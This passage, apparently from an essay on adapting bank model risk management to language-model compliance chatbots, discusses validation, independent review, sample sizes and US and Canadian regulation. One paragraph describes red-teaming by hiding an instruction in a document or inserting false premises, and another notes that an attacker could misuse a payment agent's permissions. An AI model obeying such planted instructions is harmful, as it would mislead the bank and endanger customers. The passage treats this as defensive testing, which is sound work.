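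Small tests also miss rare answers. When the dislike message was sent separately, 50 runs produced seven different albums and 300 runs produced eleven. The four extra albums were all rare, but a rare answer in compliance work may be expensive.

A bank that buys a credit model can ask for the model's development data, test results and known limitations. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), which represents retail banks, told the White House's science and technology office that banks can struggle to get even part of this information about AI models, particularly if they are small or mid-sized and the supplier is large. It wants federal regulators to use their power to directly examine suppliers that refuse to provide information. A single examination could serve many banks, although it would not show how the model performs with a particular bank's documents.

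When a model's inner workings are secret, a bank's main substitute for inspecting them is to test the model from the outside. Garcia-Lorite and Merino's method needs only the model's answers. They acknowledge that a bank cannot verify that repeated answers from a closed model are independent. For example, if the supplier stored an answer and returned it each time, 100 identical replies would be evidence from a single run.

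Hsu recommends running a second model alongside the first and comparing their answers, a practice called champion-challenger. Reviewers can then check the answers that differ. Matching answers can still be wrong, because two models that learned from the same mistaken article may repeat its error.

### Effective challenge

Effective challenge is critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. For a credit model, a statistician outside the development team can rebuild the model and compare the results. Reviewers of a chatbot that interprets rules must understand both payments law and retrieval software, and few people know both well.

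The people who know the law best often work in the compliance department, but that department may also own the chatbot, in which case they would be reviewing their own tool. Hsu raises a similar question about AI coding tools, where it is unclear which staff belong to the first line of defence and which to the second. He suggests matching the reviewers' independence to the risk of the use.

The Consumer Bankers Association considers independent review increasingly burdensome and argues that the lowest-risk models may not need it before use. A chatbot whose answers become policy is not among the lowest-risk models, but reviewing it independently need not take a large separate team. Independence matters most in choosing the test questions and marking the answers, because a developer who does both can easily get good results without meaning to cheat. One lawyer from outside the project could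 choose the questions and mark a sample of the answers.

Red-teaming helps reviewers test a chatbot with questions that staff do not normally ask. A reviewer could insert a false premise, hide an instruction in a document or ask about an article that does not exist. These tests are good at finding weaknesses, but reviewers cannot use them to estimate an error rate, because the questions were chosen to make the chatbot fail.

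### Whether the adapted methods are adequate

The argument that model risk management is adequate for language models has four premises:

1. A wrong answer from a language model creates the same kind of risk as a wrong number from a credit model.
2. The principles of model risk management are general enough to cover text.
3. Banks can carry out the necessary tests.
4. Banks have a clear duty to apply them.

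The case for the first premise is that in both cases a bank relies on the output, and the harm comes from error or misuse. Hsu objects that a language model is also software, because it can carry out tasks, and a service, because banks buy it from suppliers. Banks manage models, software and services through separate procedures, and he thinks it would be a category error to treat AI as "close enough" to fit one of them. He compares this to how markets and regulators treated all AAA-rated debt, including complex mortgage products, as low-risk before the 2008 financial crisis. Applying all three procedures could also fail if none of them dealt with what is new about AI.

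Model risk management is therefore not sufficient by itself, but a bank can combine it with other controls. It can test the chatbot's accuracy as it would a model's, restrict its permissions as it would for other software, and manage the supplier through its third-party procedures. Hsu includes this kind of integration among the approaches banks are likely to take. The premise that wrong answers are the main danger holds well for a chatbot that only answers questions. It is weaker for an agent that can release payments, because an attacker could misuse the agent's permissions even if its decisions were usually good.

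Several groups support the second premise, some of which would benefit if regulators wrote no new rules. The Alliance for Innovative Regulation and Google Cloud advocate continuing to use existing model risk frameworks for generative AI, which Google sells to banks. The Consumer Bankers Association, writing before the April 2026 exclusion, called the 2011 guidance an effective foundation but wanted regulators to clarify how it applied to AI. An article in Open Banker points out that model risk management already has testing practices for AI, though it argues this most directly for AI that produces quantitative estimates.

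Merrison takes the opposite view. He had written on the assumption that SR 11-7 covered generative AI, but after the exclusion he concluded that no interpretation could make the guidance fit. He says the 2011 guidance suited systems whose soundness could be expressed in a few equations, and never fit generative AI well.

In his newsletter, Sultan Meghji advises banks to put their high-risk AI through the existing model risk programme and document where it does not fit and how they compensate. This works for outcomes analysis and monitoring, where banks can use the old principles to design new tests that a chatbot can fail. It works less well for conceptual soundness. A bank can record that nobody can explain the model as a whole, and can do more testing to compensate, but it still won't know how the model will handle a question unlike those in the test.

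Chris Stanley writes in American Banker that traditional validation before deployment is "nearly impossible" for generative AI tools, because their behaviour changes after deployment, the threats they face change, and users find new applications for them. Hsu also believes that standard validation techniques cannot be applied to generative AI. He compares validation and AI evaluation to baseball and golf, which both involve hitting a ball with a stick but require different skills.

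Stanley's reasons are strongest for a general assistant that staff can use for anything, but a compliance chatbot can be much more limited. Language models do not usually learn from their users between updates, so a bank that runs an open model on its own computers, or negotiates a fixed version with its supplier, can test the same model its staff will use. Hsu's disagreement is partly about terminology, since the evaluations he recommends serve much the same purpose as outcomes analysis.

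However, the premise fails for rare errors. Showing that a chatbot's error rate is below 0.1% takes at least 3,000 answers without an error. If an expert spends 15 minutes checking each one, testing one version of one chatbot takes 750 hours. The premise also fails for broad standards on which experts disagree. In both cases, the bank cannot show that the chatbot is accurate enough, so it has to limit what the chatbot may do.

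The premise of a clear duty is weakest in the United States, where banks were already interpreting their duty differently before the exclusion. Only two of the 13 banks Risk.net canvassed, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs, validated language models by default, according to its *Risk Management* page. The others, including Citi and JP Morgan, decided whether to validate them according to risk. The count comes from Xiao's (2026) feature, *Model risk in the age of generative AI*, which appeared four days before the agencies replaced SR 11-7.

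The exclusion means the federal guidance on models does not apply to text generators, but it leaves open what banks should do instead. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, defended the exclusion in a May speech. She said supervisors had gradually stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose, and that new technologies may need a different approach. That is a good reason not to judge a chatbot by the standards for a credit model, but it does not justify leaving the chatbot untested. Risk.net's commentary on the exclusion urged banks to keep validating.

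Several commentators reply that the duty survives in other forms. Stanley writes that banks must still know the risk, where the output goes and who is accountable. Merrison lists fair lending law, consumer credit reporting law and supplier risk expectations among the rules that still apply. Patrick Harker, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia until 2025, similarly argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely, even though the federal guidance did not set rules.

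These replies establish that a bank must obey the law and control its risks, but not that it must measure how often its chatbot is wrong. A bank whose chatbot happened to give good answers could meet every obligation on Merrison's list for years without testing it. The OCC's framework and the state examiners' guide make examiners more likely to ask about testing, but a federal examiner who finds that a bank has done none still has no specific requirement to cite. The premise is much stronger in Canada, where supervisors will explicitly expect validation from May 2027, and for the largest UK banks.

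Stanley also warns that requiring too much validation can do harm, because a bank that cannot deploy defensive AI while it waits for approval may be more exposed to attackers who use AI without validating it. This is a serious argument for approving cybersecurity tools quickly. It is much weaker for a chatbot that interprets rules, because staff can read the rulebook themselves while the bank finishes its tests.

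Merrison saw the agencies' planned request for information as a chance for banks to influence what replaces SR 11-7 for generative AI, and in May he urged banks to start drafting responses. As a sign of what regulators may want, he pointed to a November 2025 statement by Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, that decisions by generative AI need to be "well controlled, numerically and legally precise, explainable, and replicable". Explainability would be the hardest of these to achieve. Banks can get close to replicable answers by fixing the model version, documents and settings, and they can measure legal precision with expert-marked questions, at least for common errors.
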